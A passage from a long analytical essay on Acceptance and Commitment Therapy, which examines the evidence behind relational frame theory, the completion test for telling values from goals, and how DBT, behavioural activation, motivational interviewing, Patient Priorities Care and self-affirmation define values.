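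The same research group's 2018 follow-up, *Common Physical Properties Improve Metaphor Effect*, had 84 participants and again found that a physical likeness between the story and the pain helped. It added no comparable evidence that including something important on the far side helped.

In *Appetitive augmental functions and common physical properties in a pain-tolerance metaphor*, Pendrous, Hulbert-Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the original experiment with 89 students and staff at a British university. They registered their plan and analysis in advance. A computer played the recordings, and neither the participants nor the experimenter knew who was hearing which version. They also edited the scripts to give all four the same length and equally strong wording. They found no change in pain tolerance in any group.

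In the original study, even the students who imagined swimming through filth towards an identical landscape lasted 39% longer the second time. In the replication nobody improved, so something besides the importance of the far side must have differed. It may have been the water, which was at 3°C in the replication. Sierra and colleagues had deliberately used warmer water than usual because earlier research suggested that people find it easier to apply a strategy in it. The replication may also have missed a real effect by chance. Pendrous and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and a smaller effect would have been easier to miss.

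McLoughlin and Roche accept that the replication may have missed a real effect, but they call the effect "temperamental" and say that a clinical technique has to work in messier conditions than a laboratory's. That seems fair. The replication was the more careful study, and for now there is no good reason to tell therapists that this kind of wording helps people bear pain.

Researchers at Mississippi State University have run a trial closer to Martin's situation (NCT06372275), described in MedPath's *Investigating Two Prototype Mobile App Interventions to Increase Physical Activity*. They aimed to recruit 70 adults who wanted to exercise more, and randomly assigned them to write every day for 28 days, either about their values or in general self-reflection. Each day the app gave the values group a random prompt from one of four kinds, based on hierarchy, condition ("if I do this, then..."),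 distinction or perspective-taking. Participants rated their motivation to exercise before and after writing.

Since everyone in the values group would see all four kinds, about seven times each, the researchers could compare how the same person responded to thinking of exercise as part of something and as a means to it. That comparison would have to come from the daily ratings, because the main outcome, self-reported physical activity, covers the whole trial and can't show the effect of each kind. MedPath's 2025 entry lists the trial as completed but has no results.

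### Does the therapy rest on the theory?

A contributor to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Common Misunderstandings About ACT / RFT* calls ACT "the ONLY psychotherapy with a vigorous basic science of cognition underneath it". McLoughlin and Roche think that ACT researchers have asserted this connection to basic science much more often than they have shown it. They examine a review that counted 521 papers on relational frame theory between 2009 and 2016. Only 288 were empirical, and the reviewers had classed 128 of those as about something else. Of the remaining papers, at most 160, 47 used a single test of implicit bias, which is little help to a therapist. Many other studies in the field have fewer than ten participants.

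McLoughlin and Roche chose the swamp experiment as the theory's best case because it was the only clear example they knew of a clinical prediction tested with a robust design and an independent replication. They also name three later publications that discuss this research without mentioning the failed replication, though they acknowledge that the writers may not have known about it.

Some relational frame theory researchers also have doubts about ACT's clinical terms, such as "values" and "defusion". They conclude in *Scientific Ambition the Relationship Between RFT and Middle level Terms in ACT* (2018) that these terms cause problems in some contexts, and that calling them "functional" does not solve the problems.

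Hayes, Hofmann and Ciarrochi (2023) replied to McLoughlin and Roche and other critics in *The Idionomic Future of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. They chose not to answer point by point, and cited 1,041 randomised trials of ACT with 81,101 participants. Those trials bear on whether ACT works, but McLoughlin and Roche had already accepted that it does and were asking how.

The more relevant part of the reply is that ACT deliberately uses separate clinical and technical vocabularies. An everyday word belongs in the clinic if it directs people's attention to something important and researchers can later explain at least part of it in technical terms. This is a reasonable standard, and "values" arguably meets it, because augmenting and hierarchical framing offer a partial explanation. But that explanation still needs evidence, and the result of the best experiment did not replicate. McLoughlin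 and Roche suggest saying only that ACT developed alongside relational frame theory and aims to be consistent with it, and present evidence supports little more than that.

### Who checks the values?

The other dispute is about functional contextualism, the philosophy behind both ACT and relational frame theory. Functional contextualists count a statement as true if it helps them reach a goal they have set. They can justify a smaller goal by a larger one, but they can only state their largest goal, not justify it. This worried Ruiz and Roche, who listed purposes that Hayes had said an analyst might have, including looking intelligent and getting put into a mental hospital. They argued that if scientists' deepest purposes are personal, private and beyond criticism, scientists don't have to answer to anyone, and they compared this with Machiavelli's advice to princes.

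McLoughlin and Roche applied the same criticism to therapy. A therapist might privately want an interesting case study and steer the client towards one, which would count as success by the therapist's own values. In their view, professional codes don't remove the problem, because the philosophy comes before the code and the therapist would also use it to decide whether to follow the code.

Hayes and colleagues reply that the critics confuse two meanings of "goal". Functional contextualism has one scientific goal, stated publicly and in advance, which is to predict and influence behaviour with precision, scope and depth. A scientist's private ambitions are separate. In their example, a scientist who secretly wants power and lies about data to get it has a different goal, and the lies won't help anyone predict behaviour or repeat the findings. Other people can also reject a publicly stated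 goal and "vote with their feet".

This deals well with the faked data and the secrecy, but it doesn't provide a check on which values people choose. Precise influence over behaviour would be as useful to a propagandist as to a therapist, and stating an aim openly wouldn't make it a good one. Within ACT, clients judge their goals by their values, but they have no higher standard for judging the values themselves. So the charge is partly right, though it is less specific to ACT than McLoughlin and Roche suggest. Chemists can't learn from chemistry what they should make either, and have to get their ethics from somewhere else.

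Skinner tried to build in a check by judging cultural practices on whether they help the culture survive. Ruiz and Roche report an objection from the psychologist John Staddon. A study sponsored by Philip Morris had calculated that smoking saved the Czech state $1,227 per death in pensions, housing and health care. Staddon wrote that perhaps a country that encouraged its people to smoke would do better in the long run, and that no scientist could foresee enough to rule this out. Even if a scientist could, most people would still want to object to the policy. Ruiz and Roche turn to the philosopher John Dewey, and want behaviour analysts to debate their ethical principles openly as a community. An ACT therapist with a troubling client would then at least have colleagues to answer to, though the standards would come from those colleagues rather than from the theory of values.

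## Does asking whether something could ever be finished separate values from goals?

Relational frame theory doesn't by itself separate values from goals, so much depends on the completion test, which asks whether something could ever be finished. In the training video *Values vs Goals*, Harris warns that almost everyone confuses values with goals. He contrasts getting married, which a person could in theory cross off a list, with being loving, which is ongoing.

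The completion test does not define values and goals. For it to do so, everything a person could finish would have to be a goal, and everything a person could never finish would have to be a value. Both claims have counterexamples, and the word "could" is a problem even without them.

### What counts as finishing

Under a literal reading of the completion test, writing out all the prime numbers is a value, because there are infinitely many and nobody could finish. The philosopher Kieran Setiya draws a distinction in *The Midlife Crisis* (2014) that avoids this problem. He calls an activity "telic", from the Greek word for a goal, if it aims at an end point at which it would be complete, and "atelic" if it doesn't. Walking home is telic, while going for a walk with no destination is atelic. Setiya counts listing the primes as telic, because the person is aiming at an end point even though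 they can't reach it. So the completion test works better if the question is whether the activity aims at an end point, regardless of whether anyone could reach it.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, replying to Setiya in *Against Seizing the Day*, mentions a check that linguists use. People can stop an atelic activity, but they can't finish it. A woman who looks after her mother stops when her mother dies, but it would be strange to say she had finished.

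Setiya thinks, though he isn't certain, that Aristotle was making the same distinction in a difficult passage of the *Metaphysics*. Someone who is still learning something has not yet learned it, whereas someone who is seeing something has already seen it. This suggests another way to put the question, which is to ask whether a person interrupted halfway would already have done the thing. A man whose phone rings while he is booking a hotel hasn't booked one, but if it rings while he is being patient with his daughter, he has already been patient. A client may find this version more useful than asking what goes on for ever, because it concerns something they could be doing this afternoon.

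Whether an activity could ever be finished still depends on how the person describes it. In one of Setiya's examples, someone can study Aristotle in order to write an essay, or write an essay in order to study Aristotle. The two look the same to an observer, so the test can classify aims but not behaviour, and a therapist has to find out which aim the client has.

### Aims that never end

Suppose Ruth has high blood pressure, so she takes a tablet every morning and has given up salted crisps. She will never finish keeping her blood pressure down, though she could stop, and if she is interrupted she has already been doing it. Her aim therefore passes every version of the test. But she cares about it only because she doesn't want a stroke. If her doctor told her that high blood pressure was harmless, she would start eating crisps again. Under ACT's definition, the main reward of a valued activity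 comes from doing it, and Ruth gets no such reward.

Aims that have no end point but don't seem to be values are common. The psychologist Robert Emmons studies personal strivings, the things a person is typically trying to do, by asking people to complete the sentence "I typically try to...". Someone might write "look younger than I am" or "avoid arguments with my boss". Neither has an end point, and an ACT therapist would hesitate to call either one a value. This is consistent with Setiya's distinction, which concerns only whether an activity has an end point. He points out that people may go for a stroll, which has no end point, just to get their energy back for work.

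An ACT author could answer with Harris's (2019) account of needs in *Values vs. Desires, Wants, Needs, Feelings, Virtues, Morals, Ethics*. Each meal is a goal that a person achieves, but the need to eat comes back. Harris suggests calling a need an "overarching goal", which people pursue all their lives without permanently achieving it. Ruth's blood pressure fits this well. Taking today's tablet is a goal, low blood pressure is the overarching goal, and the value might be treating her body with care.

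This is sensible advice for a therapist, but it undermines half of the completion test. If some goals never end, having no end point isn't enough to make something a value. Telling values apart from those goals requires Harris's other description of values, as desired qualities of action.

An ACT author could also add a second question, the instrumental test, which asks whether the person cares about something only for what it brings. The word "only" is needed because a rule against all outside aims would exclude being a patient parent as well as taking Ruth's tablets. Kauppinen calls an activity strongly atelic if it has no aim beyond itself, like the walk with no destination, and calls parenting weakly atelic because it has no end point but parents are trying to do something for their children. Many of the examples ACT authors favour are also weakly atelic.

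Kauppinen's account also suggests why friendship and low blood pressure differ. A friendship exists only through what friends do together, and only for as long as they keep doing it. Low blood pressure doesn't depend on Ruth's efforts in that way, since an implant might keep it down while she forgot about it.

In *Values as Leading Principles in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, the psychologist Hank Robb (2007), writing from within ACT, reaches a similar view using the example of fishing. People can choose to go fishing, but they can't choose to catch fish. Robb argues that they approve of the pursuit, and that any catch is part of it. Yet he wouldn't go if he knew there were no fish, because that wouldn't be fishing. A possible result can help make an activity worth doing without being the whole reason for it.

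### Aims that end but still matter

The other half of the test has trouble with aims that people can finish but care about for their own sake. Suppose Tom spends two weeks arranging his father's funeral. He wants the right hymns, his father's old workmates in the front pews and a eulogy that describes his father as he was. The task is finished once the funeral is over, but Tom isn't doing it to get something else, and it may matter more to him than anything else he does that year.

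ACT authors would call the funeral a goal and look for the value it serves, such as being a loving son. Harris would add that Tom's values describe how he wants to behave while he arranges it, perhaps patiently with his sister and honestly in the eulogy. That is true, but it makes the funeral sound like an opportunity for Tom to be a good son, when he is thinking about his father. If the vicar gets his father's name wrong throughout, something important has gone wrong even though Tom has acted lovingly. Unlike the couple with the flooded hotel, who can go away another weekend, Tom cannot hold the funeral again.

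Setiya's essay contains a better answer. A wedding ring matters because of the marriage it stands for, but it isn't a tool for producing it. In the same way, the funeral can matter because of Tom's love for his father without being a means to anything. ACT's phrase "in the service of" could cover this relation, and so could hierarchical framing, with the funeral as part of being his father's son. An ACT author can then still call the funeral a goal, as long as they don't assume goals matter only as means. Setiya says it would be a mistake to deny that projects can have worth of their own.

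The two questions give four kinds of aim:

| | Matters for itself | Matters only for what it brings |
|---|---|---|
| No end point | Being a loving partner | Keeping blood pressure down |
| Has an end point | Giving a father a worthy funeral | Renewing a passport |

The completion test separates aims that have an end point from those that don't, but ACT's values are also all wanted for themselves. Even these two criteria together are too broad. Being happy has no end point and people want it for itself, yet ACT excludes it because it is a feeling. The requirement that a value be a quality of action rules out both happiness and healthy blood pressure, so it is a better definition than the completion test. The test is still worth using because a client can answer it in a few seconds and it identifies goals such as promotions and weddings.

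It also matters whether ACT is right to care so much about end points. Setiya argues that a life made up of projects is in some way self-defeating, because finishing a project removes it from the person's life. He compares this to making friends in order to say goodbye to them. At 20, the philosopher John Stuart Mill realised that he wouldn't be happy even if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. Setiya's remedy is to care more about activities that have no end point, much as therapists following the 1999 manual turn clients from goals towards values.

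Kauppinen replies that finished projects often make later ones possible. A student who completes a philosophy degree can see questions worth working on that they couldn't see before. Kauppinen also thinks that endless activities can be empty, and imagines someone whose whole future is hanging out with the lads and then dying. He seems right about that, since having no end point keeps an activity from being used up but doesn't make it worth doing.

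### Psychologists who call values goals

Many psychologists outside ACT would find the question slightly odd because they count values as a kind of goal. Steinert (2023) reports in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists interested in values take them to be broad motivational goals or guiding principles.

In the best-known version, Shalom Schwartz, whose surveys compare values across countries, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He adds in *Understanding values* that these goals motivate action. Holding across situations separates values from narrower goals. Honesty can matter at work, at home and on a tax return, whereas being on time for Thursday's meeting concerns only that meeting. The definition leaves open whether a value has an end point. Schwartz's list includes benevolence, which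 an ACT therapist would recognise as a value, but also power and security, which look more like things to obtain. The VA handout on ACT also calls values guiding principles but distinguishes them from goals.

In *On the self-regulation of behavior* (1998), Charles Carver and Michael Scheier use feedback to explain how people act. They describe people as working a little like thermostats, which compare a room's temperature with a setting and act to close the gap. Carver and Scheier (2012), in *Goals and Behavior*, call the setting a "reference value" and treat the term as interchangeable with "goal" for most purposes. "Value" here means a quantity, like the number on a dial, so the shared word is little evidence that a person's values are goals. Carver and Scheier arrange goals in a hierarchy. Near the top are "be" goals, such as being a kind person, and below them are "do" goals, such as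 taking soup to a neighbour with flu.

Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018) use a version with three levels in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may aim to be in good physical shape, and so plan to do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon. They call top-level goals, such as being healthy, "superordinate goals" and say that these are very similar to values, have no specific end point and can hardly ever be fully achieved. In theory, values might sit one level higher, but Höchli and colleagues note that writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

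ACT's example of being a loving partner, planning a weekend away and booking a hotel forms almost the same hierarchy. Höchli and colleagues also describe the same advantage when plans go wrong. A runner who sprains an ankle can take up yoga and still be pursuing health, just as the couple can be kind to each other when the hotel cancels. So far, the two sides disagree mainly about what to call the top level. ACT reserves "goal" for aims with an end point, while the others use it for anything a person is trying to do or be.

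### Where the two sides would predict different things

Theories also disagree about what keeps people motivated. In Carver and Scheier's view, people are motivated by the gap between how things are and how they want them to be. Reaching a goal closes the gap and ends the motivation, which is one reason dieters regain weight. Höchli and colleagues argue that superordinate goals keep motivating people because the gap never quite closes. ACT also expects values to keep motivating people, but because acting on them is itself rewarding.

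An experiment showing that people persist longer with a broad, endless aim would therefore be consistent with both views. Höchli and colleagues base their claim largely on inference. They reason that if closing the gap makes people relax, keeping it open should stop them from relaxing. To test the two views against each other, researchers would need cases in which either the gap or the reward is present without the other.

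One such case is a woman who thinks she is already as good a friend as she wants to be. If she is motivated by the gap between the friend she is and the friend she wants to be, we would expect her to ease off, but if she finds being a friend rewarding in itself, we would expect her to carry on. Another is a man who believes he will never be a patient person. Höchli and colleagues say people may give up when a goal looks too far away, because motivation depends on the expected chance of success as well as importance. In ACT, a value has no endpoint to reach, so his pessimism should discourage him less as long as he can find something patient to do today.

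Unfinished goals can also distract people. Höchli and colleagues cite experiments in which unfinished goals made people worse at unrelated tasks, such as anagrams, until they formed a specific plan. If values are goals that nobody ever finishes, reminding a father that he wants to be attentive should also make him worse at anagrams, but it shouldn't if an attentive father already has what he wants. Testing this would be fairly cheap and more interesting than asking people how motivated they feel.

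Feelings are harder to use as evidence. According to *The Way is the Goal*, Carver and Scheier assume that people feel good when they are quickly closing the gap to a goal and bad when progress is too slow. A couple who have been steadily loving for thirty years aren't closing any gap, so on this view they should get little pleasure from it. On ACT's account, the reward should continue, but acting on a value can also feel unpleasant, so the couple feeling low one day wouldn't refute it.

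Each side could also explain away a result that went against it. A goal theorist could say that the couple face a small new gap every morning, and an ACT theorist could say that anyone who gave up must have had a goal all along. The ACT reply would be worse, because it would make it true by definition that values keep motivating people. Researchers could rule out that reply by deciding from people's own wording, before the experiment starts, which aims count as values. Both explanations could also be right, with the gap getting someone started and the reward keeping them at it.

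### The same aims under both names

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan to explain motivation, divides aims by their content. Intrinsic aims include close relationships, personal growth and helping the community. Extrinsic aims include money, fame and good looks, which people mostly want for what they bring or for how others will react. People who care more about intrinsic aims tend to report greater well-being, though nearly all the evidence is correlational. This division resembles the one between the columns of the table above and has little to do with whether an aim can be finished. Researchers in this tradition use "goals", "aspirations" and "values" for the same aims, sometimes within a single paper.

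The Korsa trial shows how this can affect a result. Korsa is an ACT course for students that meets in a group for two and a half hours a week over five weeks. Students do a version of the birthday-speech exercise set at their eightieth birthday, and the group leaders teach them the difference between values and goals. Researchers in Quebec randomly assigned 137 university students to the course or a waiting list, and measured how important intrinsic and extrinsic values were to them before and after.

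On a scale from 1 to 7, the average importance of extrinsic values fell from 3.12 to 3.01 in the Korsa group and rose from 3.18 to 3.25 on the waiting list. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the students' starting scores, but small. There was no significant effect on intrinsic values (p = .24), which started at 6.19 in the Korsa group and so had little room to rise. The Korsa students also reported more fulfilling lives than those on the waiting list, but the trial gave only weak evidence that caring less about money and fame was the reason (p = .07).

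The course may not have caused the change in extrinsic values. About 35% of the Korsa group didn't fill in the second questionnaire, compared with 11% of the waiting list. Nearly a third of the Korsa group went to one session or none, and students who attended more sessions didn't change more. After several weeks of discussing what matters, some students may also have been less willing to admit wanting expensive things. The researchers didn't follow the students up, so the effect may have been brief. They also didn't compare Korsa with another course, so any friendly group might have produced the same effect.

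In the trial's questionnaire, the Aspiration Index, people rate how important it is to them to achieve various long-term goals over their lives, and the researchers reported these ratings as values. By ACT's standards, the items are a mixture. A person could achieve a particular "look" and be finished. Having good friends to count on has no end point, but it depends on the friends. Helping people in need and asking nothing in return is a way of acting, so ACT would count it as a value.

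Korsa's leaders had therefore taught students to distinguish values from goals, but the researchers measured the students' values by asking about their goals. The drop in the ratings suggests that wealth, fame and looks became slightly less important to these students as things to achieve. It doesn't show how they wanted to behave, since a student could lose interest in being rich and still treat her flatmates as before.

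## How do other clinical approaches divide values from goals?

Many therapists outside ACT would not find it odd that a questionnaire like the Aspiration Index mixes ways of acting with things to obtain. Some give patients lists of values with the same mixture. Where these therapists draw the line between values and goals depends a good deal on why they are asking, such as to relieve depression or to decide which of an elderly patient's treatments are worth the trouble.

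### Behavioural activation

Depressed people often stop seeing friends and doing things they used to enjoy, which leaves them with less to feel good about. Therapists using behavioural activation try to reverse this by planning activities with the patient, who does them regardless of mood. In one version, Brief Behavioral Activation Treatment for Depression, the therapist and patient use the patient's values to help choose the activities. *The efficacy of a behavioral activation intervention among depressed US Latinos*, the plan for a trial of the Spanish-language manual, describes the opening sessions.

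From the first session, the patient keeps a daily record of what they do and rates each activity for enjoyment and importance. In the second session, patient and therapist discuss life areas and the values that go with them. In the plan's example, the life area is relationships, the value is being a caring husband, and the activity is taking his wife out once a month. An ACT therapist would use the same labels for the life area and the value. The main difference is that under this plan the therapist can go straight from the value to an activity the patient can put in a diary, without setting a larger goal in between.

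Rating each activity for both enjoyment and importance seems a good idea. An evening of television might score high for enjoyment and low for importance, while a phone call to a difficult brother might do the reverse. The therapist also has some of this activity record before they discuss values in detail, so if a man says his family matters most but spent ten minutes with them all week, they can talk about that. The bull's-eye drawing in ACT gives only the patient's overall impression of how they are living.

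In behavioural activation, though, values are mainly a way of finding activities that will reward the patient and so lift their mood. *Expanding first-line options for depression*, the plan for a trial comparing behavioural activation with yoga, describes activities that the patient finds "enjoyable and/or important". The researchers also revised the manual to include pleasant activities with no explicit link to a value. An ACT therapist wouldn't object to a patient taking a long bath, but wouldn't call it valued action. If the husband became more caring but stayed just as depressed, behavioural activation would have failed at its main task, whereas ACT would have achieved part of its aim.

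### Dialectical behaviour therapy

The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for people at high risk of suicide, many of whom struggle to control intense emotions. Patients learn practical skills, usually in a group. They work on values in the part of the course about regulating emotions, because Linehan thinks people cope better with a loss when they have other good things in their lives.

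In *DBT Skills Training Manual*, Linehan (2015) defines values much as ACT does, as ways of living with no end point, and remarks on how similar the two therapies are. In one of the manual's examples, someone who values contributing to the community can do so all their life, and might make helping at a neighbourhood clean-up one goal along the way.

Patients work through a seven-step handout in Linehan (2015), *Emotion Regulation Skills*. The first step is to stop avoiding the work of building a better life. Patients then tick important values on a list, pick one to work on now, write down a few goals related to it and choose one of those goals. The last two steps are to break the goal into small actions and take one. In the worked example, the value is being productive, the goal is to get a job doing something useful, and the immediate action is to look online for nearby vacancies.

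The purpose of the exercise is to get to action, preferably in the same session, so the group moves through it quickly. Linehan tells leaders to hand out the list rather than spend long explaining what a value is, since many people don't follow the explanation. She also advises against asking patients to tick only the values that are really important, because leaders may wait a very long time for them to finish. She warns that the list can upset people by showing them how far their lives are from their values, so leaders can begin by asking for one or two values that are already present in the patient's life.

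The list has 58 specific values in 14 groups, and many of them don't fit Linehan's own definition. "Repair old relationships" and "End destructive relationships" are things a person could finish. "Make a great deal of money" and "Be respected by others" are outcomes, and the second depends on other people. The manual uses making a great deal of money as an example of a value, and getting an education as a goal that serves it. In ACT both would be goals, and the therapist would ask what the money was for.

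DBT's definition of values is close to ACT's, but Linehan adapted the list from the work of Schwartz, who counts values as a kind of goal. This probably explains the mismatch.

This may not matter much in a session. A patient who might otherwise spend the week in bed probably gains more from looking for a job than from learning that money isn't a value. But it could matter later. Suppose a woman ticks "Repair old relationships" and makes peace with her sister. If that was the only rift, she has nothing left to do under that value and needs another. If she had ticked "Work on current relationships", a different item in the same group, she would still have something to do the next time she and her sister spoke.

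### Motivational interviewing

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, at first mainly for problem drinkers, to help people who are ambivalent about changing. The counsellor tries to draw out the person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. One way is to ask about the person's values and let them notice where their conduct falls short of those values. Motivational interviewers call this developing discrepancy.

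*Personal Values Card Sort* (Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues, 2011) has 100 cards, each with a value and a short description. The person sorts them into three to five piles by importance, then picks the five to ten that matter most and ranks them. An earlier edition (2001) had cards for only three piles. The extra piles and the ranking should help when someone finds nearly every card important.

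Miller and colleagues say the interview afterwards is often the most useful part. The counsellor asks what a value means to the person and why they chose it, then how they have shown it in daily life and how they could be "even more true to this value". Suppose Gary, who drinks heavily, ranks dependability first. When the counsellor asks how he has shown it lately, he may remember the two Saturdays when he was too hungover to collect his son. The counsellor doesn't need to point out the contradiction, which will probably have more effect if Gary mentions it himself.

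The instructions contain no step for setting a goal. In a case like Gary's, drinking less was already a possible goal before he saw the cards, because it was the reason for the appointment. Valuing being dependable gives him a reason to pursue that goal, which somebody else may have suggested. An ACT therapist might also have started from the drinking, but would want to know what else being dependable could involve, including on days when he drank.

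The cards cover a much wider range than ACT's values. "Loving", defined as giving love to others, is a quality of the person's own action, but "Loved" means receiving love from those close to you. Other cards include fame, wealth, feeling good and having a happy family. Being "even more true" to generosity makes sense, but it is hard to know what being more true to fame would involve. The world peace card, however, describes working to promote peace, which a person can do today whether or not peace is ever achieved.

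Moyers and Martino (2006), in *What's Important in My Life*, adapted the cards for people with schizophrenia after finding that abstract words such as "autonomy" and "mastery" didn't work well with their clients. The original cards also left out things that might matter greatly to these clients, such as finding medication that worked. The new set mixes goals and values, and one of its cards is "Stop hearing voices". This may be what a client cares about most, though ACT therapists would call it a dead person's goal. A client who can't find it among the cards may reasonably conclude that the counsellor isn't interested.

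### Patient Priorities Care

Doctors have too many goals for older patients with several illnesses. Each illness has its own treatment guidelines, and following all of them can take up much of a patient's time. According to *Guiding Post-Hospital Recovery by ‘What Matters’*, people over 65 or so with at least three chronic conditions spend about two hours a day on healthcare tasks. On average, they also take one recommended drug that makes another of their conditions worse.

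In Patient Priorities Care, a trained staff member asks the patient what matters to them, and their doctors then try to fit treatment to the answers. Samper-Ternent and Jennings (2023), in *Older Adults With Multiple Chronic Conditions From Vulnerable Populations*, list three things to identify: core values, which give the patient's life meaning; health goals, which are specific, realistic and actionable, and reflect those values; and care preferences, which cover what the patient is willing and able to do to reach the goals.

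A man with heart failure might value his friendships. His goal might be to have lunch with old colleagues every Friday, and he might refuse to take a water tablet that keeps him close to a toilet until two in the afternoon. His doctor would learn very little about what to prescribe from knowing that he values friendship, but could suggest changing the time of the dose after learning about the lunch and his objection to the tablet. In ACT the client has to act on the value, whereas here much of the action falls to a doctor who may never have heard the conversation, so a written goal has to include more information.

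In *Patient Priorities Care*, Naik (2023) names five values that guide patients' healthcare decisions: self-sufficiency, enjoyment, connection, engagement in care, and balancing quality against length of life. The patient then picks the one goal they most want to address. The five values are useful headings, but an ACT therapist would accept few of them as they stand. Enjoyment is a feeling, and balancing quality against length of life is a choice between two things a patient may want.

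The line between values and goals also differs from the one in ACT. *Precision medicine for older adults with multimorbidity*, a review of this kind of care, calls values "the reasons behind the goals people set" and describes goals as more specific and dependent on circumstances. Its examples of goals are attending a family event, which has an end point, and staying at home for as long as possible, which doesn't. Both are goals because they are specific enough for a clinician to plan around.

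Patients seem able to supply such goals. In *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults*, 163 people stated 459 goals, nearly three each. Of these, 24.2% involved activities with family and friends, followed by shopping (6.1%), exercise (4.6%) and living independently (4.4%). The researchers judged the goals realistic. They also recorded which medicines people found helpful or bothersome. About two-thirds of those taking non-opioid painkillers found them helpful, while a quarter of those taking statins, which lower cholesterol, found them bothersome. People can't feel a statin preventing a heart attack, so a bothersome one may still be worth taking, but the doctor now knows to discuss it with them.

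It is less clear how well staff can turn these answers into different care. Naik calls the approach feasible and credits it with less burdensome care, including fewer medicines and referrals. *Implementation of Patient Priorities Care Within a VA Geriatrics Clinic* (Freytag, Dindo and colleagues, 2019) compared the records of 36 veterans who had these conversations with those of 36 who had usual care, to see what clinicians changed. It matched the patients by prognosis and clinician, but a comparison of old records in one clinic is still weak evidence that the conversations caused any change.

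*Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions* reports a larger, nonrandomized trial of 264 people. Patients receiving the new approach did not differ significantly from those in usual care in how burdensome they found treatment, how likely they were to share in decisions about medicines, or how many unhealthy days they had. They were also no more likely to feel that their care was directed towards their goals. That last result is the most worrying, because patients ought to notice when their doctors have rearranged treatment around their goals.

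This may be explained by staff not changing care enough, or by good doctors already doing some of this. In *Challenges and strategies in patients’ health priorities-aligned decision-making for older adults*, clinicians in an earlier pilot said they had used some of the strategies before joining. Either way, writing down a patient's values and goals separately doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them.

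### Self-affirmation

Linehan tells DBT groups that simply affirming their values can protect them from some of the effects of stress. This idea comes from self-affirmation, an exercise in which people write briefly about a value and why it matters to them. They don't set a goal or plan any action.

The social psychologist Claude Steele proposed the underlying theory in the 1980s. People want to see themselves as good and capable, so they become defensive when something threatens that view. A smoker may dismiss a leaflet about lung cancer because it makes him feel like a fool. If he has just written about being a loyal friend, which reminds him of something he likes about himself, he may find it easier to take the warning seriously.

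ACT therapists want values to guide what a person does, so they look for actions that serve those values. In self-affirmation, a value can help without being related to the behaviour that needs to change. A related value might even work less well, because it reminds the person of the threat. It also matters little whether the value has an end point, since the person only needs to care about it while writing.

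*Effect of Values Affirmation on Reducing Racial Differences in Adherence* tested the exercise just before a clinic visit in 960 Black and White patients with high blood pressure. Among patients whose writing the researchers assessed, 98.4% of the affirmation group affirmed a value, compared with 14.1% of the control group. Patients in the affirmation group felt more ready to manage their own health immediately afterwards. But after three and six months the exercise had not significantly improved their blood pressure or how reliably they took their medicine, and its effects did not differ between Black and White patients.

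Almost all the patients followed the instructions, so poor execution probably doesn't explain the result. The values may have suited some patients better than others. In the affirmation group, 92.3% of White patients and 83.9% of Black patients agreed that the values they had chosen strongly influenced their lives. They had chosen from a printed list, which may have left out things that mattered more to some of the Black patients. But the difference in agreement is fairly small, and it wouldn't explain why the exercise also failed to help White patients.

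### Should the value have anything to do with the tablets?

Finkelstein, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the Use of Personal Values to Promote Medication Adherence*, compared self-affirmation with an approach based on ACT. They recruited 95 people with cancer and 97 with diabetes, all prescribed a daily oral medicine, and randomly assigned them to one of three online writing exercises. The self-affirmation group wrote about a value without connecting it to their medicine, while the ACT group wrote about a value and connected it to their medicine. The control group wrote about the procedures for taking the medicine.

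In a self-affirmation exercise, Ruth, the woman with high blood pressure from the last section, might write about her loyalty to an old friend and never mention her health. In the ACT version, she might write that taking her tablet each morning is part of treating her body with care.

A month later, the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they had taken their medicine. While writing, both values groups were in a more positive mood than the control group (p < .001). People who wrote about a value without connecting it to their medicine had fewer negative feelings than those who made the connection (p = .006). They also had more positive feelings, but this difference just missed statistical significance (p = .054). The type of illness made no difference to these findings.

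Self-affirmation theory predicts the results for mood, since thinking about the medicine also means thinking about being ill. These results are less damaging to ACT than they may look, because ACT therapists don't treat a bad feeling during an exercise as a sign that the exercise has failed. But they do expect a value to help people act, and linking it to the medicine had no detectable benefit for action either.

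The trial leaves considerable doubt about both methods. It had only about 64 people in each group, relied on their own reports of taking medicine, and gave them one writing session with no therapist. Thinking about procedures may also have helped the control group, making any benefit from the values exercises harder to detect. Among people who started in a low mood, those whose mood improved more during the session later reported a greater improvement in taking their medicine (p = .003). Improving people's mood may therefore help, but Finkelstein and colleagues couldn't randomly assign mood improvement, and the people whose mood improved more may have differed in other ways.

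### What counts as a value

DBT, Patient Priorities Care and behavioural activation start with values and then identify goals or activities that serve them. Motivational interviewers also use values as reasons for change, although the change may come up before the values do. Self-affirmation is the exception because it has no goals. The approaches also differ from ACT in what counts as a value.

ACT is the strictest of these approaches about free choice. All of them ask people for their own values, and DBT has a check much like the one in the 1999 ACT manual. The DBT leader asks patients whether they would still take courses to become educated if they could never tell anyone. But Linehan allows that a person may value approval highly, and may then have to live partly by other people's values. Her list includes "Do what I am told and follow rules". An ACT therapist would suspect that someone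 who ticked this was seeking approval. Miller and colleagues have cards for duty, tradition and obeying the will of God, and a person can rank any of them first without showing that they chose it freely. This seems fairer to people who regard a duty as binding whether or not they chose it.

Behavioural activation, like ACT, separates life areas from values. The other approaches are less strict about this. Motivational interviewing includes family and music among its values cards, and Patient Priorities Care treats "connection" as a value. A broad word like "connection" can start a conversation, but a doctor or counsellor still has to find out what the person means by it.

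Only DBT shares ACT's explicit rule that values never end, but DBT's own list of values doesn't always follow it. If someone says they value making a lot of money, a DBT leader can accept this as a value and help them find a goal that serves it. A motivational interviewer would also accept it, but would ask why it matters to the person. An ACT therapist would call it a goal and ask a similar question.

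## What do the questionnaires measure, and can they tell values from goals?

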